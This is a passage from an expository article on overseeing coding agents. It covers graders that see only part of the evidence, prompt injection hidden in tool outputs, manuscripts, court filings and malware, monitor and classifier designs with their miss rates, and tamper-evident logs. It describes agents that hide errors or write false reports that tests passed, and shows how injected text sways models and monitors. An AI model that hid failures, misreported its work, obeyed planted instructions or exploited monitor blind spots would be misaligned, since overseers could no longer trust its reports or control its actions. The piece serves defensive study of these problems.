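With other kinds of missing evidence, no way of scoring the same observations leads to the right behavior. In another of the paper's examples, adapted here to the booking site, the grader never sees the reminder results. The agent can fix only the conversion function, repair the reminders as well, or give up. The full repair is best, but 5% of the time it breaks the program in a way that looks to the grader like giving up. If the grader scores work that looks finished higher than giving up, the agent gets its highest average score from the partial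 fix, which never visibly fails. If the grader scores such work lower, the agent gets its highest score by giving up.

A training algorithm can do better if it accounts for the person's limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this on four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behavior. They gave the algorithm the person's exact beliefs about what that person couldn't see. It found the best behavior in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the person's choices how much they value each method.

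Simulated evidence creates a similar limit. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces slow experiments with a language model's predictions of their results, so the agent learns to raise the predicted score, which may differ from the real one. Even a grader that scored the predicted results flawlessly would pass the prediction errors on to the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, warns that a verifier working from a wrongly predicted state may also reject a correct action.

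The grader therefore needs better observations, though not necessarily for every attempt. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few assessments based on full observations, which take more work, with many based on partial observations. On the booking site, the grader could run the forty-minute reminder tests on a random tenth of training attempts. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the work looks finished, but 0 if the agent gives up or the tests reveal a fault. The partial fix then averages 0.90 and the full repair 0.95, so training favors the full repair, as long as the agent can't tell which attempts the grader will test.

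## Instructions hidden in tool outputs, and monitors that never see those outputs

The simulator praised itself in text that was supposed to be a tool's output, and its grader read that text. Prompt injections also arrive in tool outputs, when the agent reads files or web pages written by people who have nothing to do with its task. They can make the agent act against its user, or mislead a monitor that reads the same outputs. A developer can protect the monitor by withholding tool outputs from it, but the monitor then also loses the evidence they contain.

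### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool output as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a web page less authority than a user. But the model only learns this priority through training, and nothing in how it processes text prevents it from acting on a sentence in a file. For example, a model reviewing a program also reads the programmer's comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program.

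A model may notice that text is odd and follow it anyway. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asking for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that a person looking at the page couldn't see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the extra problem. The answer was harmless, but the hidden text had changed what the assistants took their task to be.

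In the booking site example, the agent fetched a web page about the time-zone library. A monitor that gets the full trajectory reads that page too, so the agent's choice of pages affects whose writing the monitor reads. Each fetch makes it more likely that the monitor will read text aimed at models. If one page in 1,000 contained such text, an agent that fetched 200 pages at random would have an 18% chance of fetching at least one of them.

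Agents choose which pages to fetch, and people who plant hidden instructions try to influence that choice. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One site posed as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service, and the attackers had pushed both up the search results. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, four of which made a fraudulent payment. Two models judged the fake cryptocurrency site to be legitimate, but none did once Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. A monitor with its own reference can therefore judge a page better than one that has only the page the agent picked.

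An agent can unintentionally pass such text on, even if it doesn't obey it. Suppose the booking agent copies an example from the documentation into the conversion function, comments included. A monitor that sees only the changed lines will read whatever the page's author wrote in those comments. The same can happen if the agent quotes the page in its report, or saves it in a notes file that another agent opens later. Resistance to these instructions varies by model, as Zscaler's test showed, so an agent may ignore an instruction that sways the cheaper model monitoring it.

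### Manuscripts that addressed the reviewer

On July 1, 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had posted manuscripts online with hidden instructions to AI systems. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Most of the instructions were only to give a favorable review, but three outlined the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

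One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defense because a trap needs only a neutral instruction that reveals AI use, and these instructions all benefited the author. Publishers' policies also varied. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

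Nobody has shown that the 18 papers got better reviews as a result. An earlier experiment that Lin cites found that injected text could raise average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, the hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. A monitor's instructions can therefore offer some protection, but one short test is weak evidence for relying on them.

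The next year, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set the kind of neutral trap that Lin had in mind, to check reviewers who had agreed not to use language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each submission, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any model to include both in its review.

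The organizers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and a person checked each one. The conference removed these reviews. Each submission had a designated reviewer who was answerable for it, and the conference rejected the 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The absence of the phrases is much weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have edited them out or the model may not have followed the instruction.

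In a trial before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and this number matters more for the design of monitors. The models were doing a monitor's job, reading someone's work to judge it, and the instruction came from neither the author nor the person requesting the review. An instruction to change the verdict might succeed less often, because this one was harmless and developers train models to resist harmful ones. Still, the rate is far too high for designers to assume that a monitor can read untrusted text without being affected.

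The organizers of another conference, NeurIPS, then used a similar method. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, found hidden instructions in a paper, wrongly assumed that its authors had written them and initially rejected it. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading other researchers' discussion of the issue. Auer had noticed the instructions but misjudged their source because nothing in the file showed who had added them. A monitor that finds such text in a trajectory has the same problem, since the agent may have written it or only fetched it.

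### Court filings and software packages

On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, Brazil, penalized two lawyers for a hidden instruction in a claim they had filed for a worker. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* reports that Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian courts use to review filings, identified the text. Galileu was itself an intended target of the instruction, and possibly the only one.

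Accounts differ on whose AI system the lawyers hoped to influence. Jetstream Security treats the case as an attempt to manipulate the court's system. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, describes an instruction to prepare a superficial defense and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. That instruction would make sense only for an AI tool working for the employer. The employer never answered the claim, according to an article published by the Mato Grosso state bar association (OAB-MT), and the worker partly won. The court set the penalty at 10% of the claim's value, or about 84,000 reais.

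A Connecticut court found a similar instruction in July 2026, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Someone at the court noticed odd blank areas in filings by a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The court doesn't use AI to process filings, so the instruction had no effect. The judge still barred the plaintiff from filing electronically, reasoning that parties must make their arguments openly, where the other side can answer them. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against it and, when asked about the instruction, replied that it had noticed and ignored it.

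Malware writers have also included messages aimed at AI scanners. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a package posing as an extension to a popular code-checking tool contained a message telling AI systems that the code was safe. Users had downloaded the package 18,988 times, and it was still available when the report appeared. The message had no effect on how the package ran, so its only plausible purpose was to keep AI scanners from flagging the package.

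Text can also stop a monitor from reaching a verdict. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relays an analysis of spyware that opened with text likely to make a language model refuse to continue. Scanners that match known patterns or observe what a program does still worked, because they don't take instructions from the text they examine. A developer who uses a model as the monitor should treat a refusal or an empty answer as a reason to stop the action. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the monitor just by making it refuse.

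### Withholding the text: the Claude Code classifier

The surest way to keep injected text from influencing a monitor is not to show it to the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that users had stopped paying attention. In auto mode, the classifier, which is itself a model, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

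Claude Code lets the agent use tools that only read or search, and edit files inside the project folder, without review by the classifier. The classifier judges all other actions, including running shell commands, fetching web pages, changing files outside the project folder and delegating work to other agents. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or any tool output.

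Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose so that the classifier judges the action itself and isn't swayed by the agent's arguments for it. An agent about to delete something could write that the user had implicitly agreed, or that the agent had created the item itself, and a classifier that read this might treat the claim as true.

Tool outputs are withheld from the classifier because they are where hostile text enters a run. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can detect, without reading the file, that the action would send passwords to an outsider and that the user never asked for this.

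Anthropic had a practical reason as well as a principled one for leaving out the agent's messages and the tool outputs. With them included, the classifier did worse on a set of actions in which agents had gone beyond their instructions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested because its input left out the requests.

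The agent still has to read tool outputs, so Anthropic screens them separately. Before an output reaches the agent, a probe checks it for attempts to take over the agent's behavior. If the probe finds one, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning that tells the agent to be suspicious of the content and keep to the user's request. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe, persuade the agent, and lead to an action that a classifier allows without seeing the injected text.

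### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding whether to block the action.

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' use. It measured the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions the classifier lets through, on 52 real cases of overreach and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

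| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. This trade-off makes sense when dangerous actions are rare. If 100,000 actions reached the classifier and one in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 93 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would block 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. Even with both stages, only about one block in six would stop a dangerous action, which is why Anthropic has the agent look for another approach after a block instead of ending the run. The classifier stops the agent and calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

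Retries also give the agent more chances to get an action through, just as rerunning a flaky test gives it more chances to get a pass. With a 17% miss rate and independent decisions, a dangerous action would get through within three attempts 43% of the time. The same classifier's decisions on similar commands are far from independent, so the real figure is probably lower.

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding tool outputs doesn't help with this mistake, because the misleading evidence is in the user's own words.

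Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports newer figures from a study with 1,053 paid testers. A research company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the block rate of auto mode's classifier stayed flat.

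A second test used attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research had inserted into real coding runs. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. None of these test sets matches the earlier ones, so the August figures don't show that the 17% has improved. Anthropic also didn't publish a new false-positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless work.

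The August results for prompt injection reveal little about withholding, although they look excellent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even without auto mode. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the classifier and the probe had almost nothing to catch. In the same evaluation, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. That reviewer had much more to catch, but that test didn't include Claude Code's classifier.

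### What withholding guarantees

In the original design, the classifier's verdict depends on its inputs like this:

verdict = f(user messages, tool calls)

tool calls = g(user messages, tool outputs, the agent's own reasoning)

If two runs contain the same user messages and tool calls, the classifier receives identical input, whatever the tools returned. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. But the agent writes its tool calls after reading the outputs, so a web page can influence what the agent tries to do, and the agent may copy words from the page into a command or into a script that it then runs. Anthropic strips the descriptions that the agent attaches to its calls, but it can't strip the commands, because the classifier has to judge them.

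This is harder when the main agent hands work to a second agent. The main agent's instructions replace the user's messages in the second agent's run, so everything the second agent does appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handover, when it can still recognize that the main agent chose the task. The classifier runs again when the second agent finishes, in case something that agent read has misdirected it, but a flag at that point only adds a warning to the results.

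Withholding tool outputs from the classifier also has a drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges. If the agent acts on a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the identifier from a query or made it up. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier can block this because the user didn't specify the job, but it can't distinguish this from a correct identification, so it has to block both or allow both.

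Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing evidence. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before an upload. It gets these facts independently of the agent's account. The agent may still have affected them, for example by editing the files, but it no longer decides whether the classifier receives them.

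None of this would have saved the booking site's reminders. The classifier would have allowed the test command and the web fetch, and it would not have checked the agent's edit. It decides whether an agent may take an action, and it can often do that from the action and the user's request alone. Most of the evidence about whether the finished program works is in the tool outputs, which this classifier doesn't see.

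### Keeping data apart from instructions

Other designs let a model use outside text but limit what the text can do. The simplest design filters the text before any model reads it. Four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) issued *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), which advises courts to treat everything in a filing as untrusted data. A separate program should prepare each document and pass on only the text that a person would normally see. Because the removed text may be evidence of manipulation, the program should keep it, record its page and the reason for removing it, and let a person examine it.

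This deals with invisible instructions but not visible ones. CNJ also recommends checking the model's output, but acknowledges that this has limits. A filter can catch a password, or a summary that contains the wording of a judgment, but it can't reliably catch a summary that looks impartial and leaves out one side's best argument. CNJ therefore suggests that summaries use fixed fields and cite the page behind each statement, so that a reviewer has something to check.

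A stricter design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model might extract a date from an email and store it under a label. The planner can then use the label to specify where the date should go without seeing the date itself, so no text from the email reaches the planner.

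Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. The check is ordinary code, so injected instructions can't override it. If an address came from an untrusted document, for instance, the policy can forbid sending a private file to it.

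With its security guarantee in force, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel jobs, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies, and a policy that allows too much gives no protection.

Information-flow labels apply the tracking more generally. Each piece of data has a label showing whether it is trusted and who may see it, and anything computed from it inherits the restrictions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Fides that works this way. Because nobody can say which words in a model's input influenced its answer, the system has to treat everything a model writes after reading one untrusted page as untrusted, and soon almost no action is allowed. Fides reduces this problem by hiding untrusted content from the planning model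 until the model needs it.

| Design | What the deciding model reads | What injected text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | User messages and tool calls | Influence the agent, and so the calls it makes | The origin of details is unknown |
| CNJ's preparation of filings | Text that a person could see | Instruct the model in plain view | Setting up and checking the separate system |
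| Quarantined model | The request and labels for stored values | Falsify the stored values | The planner can't react to what the text says |
| CaMeL | The request, before any outside data | Falsify values within what the policy allows | 77% of tasks solved, against 84% |
| Information-flow labels | Trusted text, and untrusted text when needed | Affect actions that the labels permit | Restrictions spread to later work |

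Labels could fix the main weakness of Anthropic's classifier. A label on the job identifier could show that it came from a query to the cluster, without revealing anything else the query returned. This would establish that the agent hadn't invented the identifier, though not that it had picked the right job. The harness or another system outside the agent's control would have to add the label.

CaMeL's fixed plan would also limit the agent's freedom to select evidence. A program written before the booking agent had seen any results might open every file the search returned and run every group of tests, so the agent couldn't stop when the results looked good. But coding depends heavily on reacting to the last step's results, so a fixed plan would suit the booking job badly. AgentDojo doesn't contain work of this kind, and the loss of usefulness on such work could be much greater than seven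 percentage points.

These designs mainly protect actions, whereas a monitor's output is a judgment. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't extend to an attack that only changes the content of a text, such as one that makes a summary of an email false. For an assistant that is a limited gap. For a monitor it is the main danger, because a false "this looks fine" is exactly what an attacker would want. (A false cue in the monitor's own brief can have the same effect without giving any instruction.)

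A monitor can still receive information through a narrow channel. On the booking site, the program that checks for the required test results could pass on only the name of each test, taken from the developer's list, and whether it passed. Hostile text in the output might corrupt a result, but the text itself wouldn't reach the monitor. When only a model can interpret the material, a quarantined model could answer fixed questions with yes, no or unclear. An injection could still make an answer wrong, so the monitor would need another source for anything important.

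## Logs, signatures and records the agent's software does not write

A program that tells the monitor which tests passed has to read the results somewhere, usually in a log that the harness wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims that operators of agents commonly make. A monitor that relies on a log needs three separate properties:

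- **Integrity:** nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it.
- **Completeness:** the log leaves out nothing that it should contain.
- **Truth:** the events in the log happened as it describes them.

Suppose the booking agent had run the reminder tests and they had failed. The log would be incomplete if the harness never recorded the run, and false if it recorded a pass. Either log could still have integrity, because nobody would need to alter it afterwards.

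### How to seal a log

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash.

A hash chain uses this to protect a log:

1. The harness writes the first entry and computes its hash.
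2. It writes the second entry, attaches the first hash, and computes a new hash from both.
3. It repeats this for every entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.

Anyone can check the log by recomputing the hashes in order. If somebody changed "failed" to "passed" in the fourth entry, its hash would no longer match the one recorded in the fifth entry.

But a person who can edit the log can also recompute every later hash. With a digital signature, the writer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that this key signed exactly these data. This stops an intruder who lacks the private key from passing off an altered log, but it doesn't stop a harness that signs its own log.

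An outside timestamp protects a log against later rewriting, even by its writer. The harness sends its latest hash to a time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs both. Since that hash depends on every earlier entry, the timestamp covers the whole log up to that moment, although the service never sees the contents. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that the timestamp establishes only that the log existed by then, not when the events in it happened.

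| Problem | Does a hash chain reveal it? | With a signature? | With an outside timestamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits an old entry and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody edits an entry and recomputes the later hashes | No | Yes, unless they have the key | Yes, if the timestamp predates the edit |
| The harness never writes an entry | No | No | No |
| The harness writes a false entry | No | No | No |

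Dai and colleagues demonstrated the last two rows of the table for a hash chain. They added one to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made aider write false logs in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a closing statement, which the model had never written, that every test had passed. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification. On the scale that Nian and colleagues use for log integrity (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed), these false logs would get the second-highest rating.

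To judge completeness, a monitor has to compare the log with something outside it. Brömme suggests a simple measure:

coverage = expected events found in the log ÷ events expected

If the developer's policy requires three groups of tests on the booking site and the log is missing one, the reminder tests, coverage is 67%. The expected number must come from the policy, because a number taken from the log would also leave out the reminder tests, and coverage would be 100%. Even full coverage can't rule out events nobody expected, such as an unauthorized upload.

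### What existing agent software keeps

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Only three of the frameworks kept an append-only log, and one of these also computed a checksum over its own log.

A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, gave the same verdict in fifteen of the sixteen cases and also found no framework with such a record. The audit excludes Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

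### What readers can and can't tell from a log

A monitor without an independent record might still spot a bad log by reading it carefully. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses each carry out fourteen programming tasks twice, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Three models then read the logs and gave a diagnosis of the fault in each program, with quoted evidence. The models also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which the researchers had recorded themselves.

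A reader had to label each quotation as the agent's own words or as corroborated by something else. The researchers used a program to trace who wrote each passage and compared its results with the reader's labels.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations that were corroborated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
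| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 55 points |

The logs were useful, since no reader named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it saw only the final code. But the readers often treated the agent's account as if something else supported it. In one log, a tool's output listed a test file as unchanged, and the agent's next message began "All checks pass". Only the tool's output counts as corroborated, although the two passages are adjacent and seem to agree.

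This definition of corroboration is generous because it includes tool output that the harness recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material recorded outside the harness, partly because the readers had just two such items to quote.

The overestimate doesn't seem limited to one set of runs. Before repeating the experiment with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, Dai and colleagues predicted that Sonnet 5 would again overestimate by at least 10 points, and it overestimated by 30.

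Readers were also poor at noticing alterations. The researchers took 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in each. One session then judged the original and a different session judged the altered copy. The last two columns below use Bayes' rule and assume that a log has an even chance of being altered.

| Reader | Flagged altered logs | Flagged unaltered logs | Chance of alteration after a flag | Chance of alteration without a flag |
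|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 90% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 71% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 67% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 79% | 41% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many logs, altered or not. Sonnet 5's flags were the most informative, yet if only one log in a hundred were altered, more than nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

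These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to notice. The researchers refined their method until Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

Missing entries were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful accounts. Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest logs more often (11 of 14) than incomplete ones (8 of 14).

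Both models did better with the invented statement about passing tests, which Sonnet 5 flagged in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. The logs contained no test output to support it. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time. A monitor's prompt therefore has to tell the model to question the log.

### A second record outside the harness

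A harness has to call the model and act on the computer's files and programs, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. A proxy (a program that all traffic to the model must pass through) stores every request and reply. Another program records which processes start and which files change on the computer.

Both recorders write to a ledger that the harness can't alter. This ledger also has a hash chain and outside timestamps, but here they protect an account written by the recorders instead of the harness.

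An ordinary program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions:

- Anything in the ledger that is missing from the log is an omission.
- Anything in the log that has no match in the ledger is an invention or an alteration.

Checking that every ledger entry appears in the log reveals omissions, such as a failed attempt, but not an invented message added to an otherwise complete log. Finding invented messages requires the reverse check, that every log entry has a match in the ledger, which can't detect omissions.

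The researchers used a program because giving the ledger to the model readers barely helped. On the main set of runs, the rate at which the readers named the fault changed by about two points or less. Most of what the readers quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words. The ledger reliably records what the agent said, including any misleading work reports, but that record isn't evidence that the agent was right.

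| Test | False or altered logs found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New logs, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New logs, with GPT-5.5 and all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The right-hand column counts false alarms from the comparison that starts with the log. That comparison needs exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that it never sends to the model. In the second test, the researchers added exemptions after seeing the logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, 37 of the 115 unaltered logs would have raised an alarm.

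The third test is therefore better evidence. It produced no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.5%. The rules were strict enough to detect mismatches, since they flagged all 199 unaltered logs when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different run. In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules found one weakness, which the researchers then fixed.

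### Tool calls that went missing by accident

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, or sent a call with an argument that SWE-agent didn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and requested another. It logged neither the rejected reply nor the rejection.

SWE-agent's logs omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls GPT-5.5 made. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs, but the logs still looked complete and orderly. Among 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

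Faults like this can also distort measurements of how honestly agents report their work. If an agent truthfully wrote that the harness had refused one of its calls, a checker comparing the report with the log would not find the call and might label the statement unfaithful.

### What the ledger can miss

A false result can enter the ledger if the harness gives it to the model as well as the log. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that reported failed tests as passes to both, so the model side of the ledger contained the same false result. The environment side had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. It raised no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately.

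The false results rarely misled the agent, which fixed the program in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the log alone that the fault remained. When it also received the ledger, it changed both answers to "fixed". Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the worry that a reader may mistake a repeated false statement for independent confirmation.

The ledger sometimes has only the exit code. A harness never sends the final tool output of a run back to the model, so the proxy can't record its contents. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs involved such an output.

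The ledger also works only if the harness can't bypass it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network route except the proxy. Blocking those routes is harder when an agent needs the web or works across several machines. The researchers' tasks also lasted at most seven minutes each.

On the booking site, the monitor could use the ledger to check whether the agent had run the reminder tests. It has to know this before it can infer anything from the agent's silence. If the agent had skipped the tests, the monitor still couldn't tell from the ledger whether the reminders work.

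### Why refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it

Zhao sets out what evidence a monitor needs to decide whether an agent followed a rule. Whoever makes the claim must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how the evidence will lead to a verdict. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
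- **Supported:** the records cover every relevant action, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither.

Zhao imagines a firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". This doesn't specify a period, a record or what counts as approval, so Zhao narrows it to the claim that a grant covered every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. A grant is a permission that a signed-in person approves before the agent sends the email, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

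Three parties keep records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records every delivery. The verdict depends on what the auditor has:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the grant came first | This email complied, but the auditor must still check the others |
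| The chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant | The email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration | This email is undecidable, because the grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from its account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

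In the third case, somebody may well have clicked "confirm", but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and the policy requires a grant from the server. Even a valid grant wouldn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

One violation contradicts the claim, no matter how many other records are missing or what they contain. To show a violation, the auditor needs a record of the delivery, evidence that the agent sent the email, and a complete log of grants with none for that email.

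Support is much harder to establish. In one possible version of March, the agent sends emails A and B, both with grants, and logs them. In another, it also sends email C without a grant and leaves C out of its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict for both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

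Signatures don't help distinguish the two versions, because in both the agent signs the same two entries and an outside service timestamps the same hash. Email C never entered the log, so every hash and signature remains valid without it. Zhao proves that the same holds whenever a violation could occur without changing the independent records. The gateway's record does distinguish the two versions, because it contains the delivery of C.

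The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. It also sets a high standard, since "supported" means that the records rule out any violation. An auditor willing to accept a small chance of error could reach a conclusion with less evidence, but Zhao does not address sampling. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use this method reach better verdicts.

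An auditor could treat the booking agent's work the same way, checking the claim that the agent ran all three groups of tests after its last edit. No reminder test ever started, so the environment side of a ledger, if complete, would contradict that claim.

### Attaching signed evidence to a change

A reviewer also can't use a log without knowing which change it belongs to. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes linking logs to changes through in-toto, an existing framework for recording how people and programs produced a piece of software.

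An in-toto statement identifies its subject by a hash, gives the type of claim, and then makes the claim. A standard signed envelope holds the statement. For a coding agent, the process would work like this:

1. A tool outside the agent's reach collects the log of every session that contributed to a change.
2. When somebody commits the change to the project, the tool signs a statement about that commit. The statement names the harness and an accountable person, and includes the hash of each log. It can also list the models, tools and human reviewers.
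3. Before the change goes live, a separate program checks the signature, confirms that the statement is about this commit, and compares each log with its hash. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it blocks the change.

If a tool later turned out to be compromised, the developer could use these statements to find every commit it had affected. The commit history alone usually doesn't contain that information.

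The statement omits any session that the collecting tool never received. If two agents worked on a change and the tool captured only one agent's session, it could still sign a valid statement about that session. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't establish that the statement is true or complete. Their design lets the tool collect events that the harness reports or record traffic through a proxy, but only the proxy provides evidence that doesn't depend on the harness's reports. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing releases, and they give no results from using the design.

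### What European law requires

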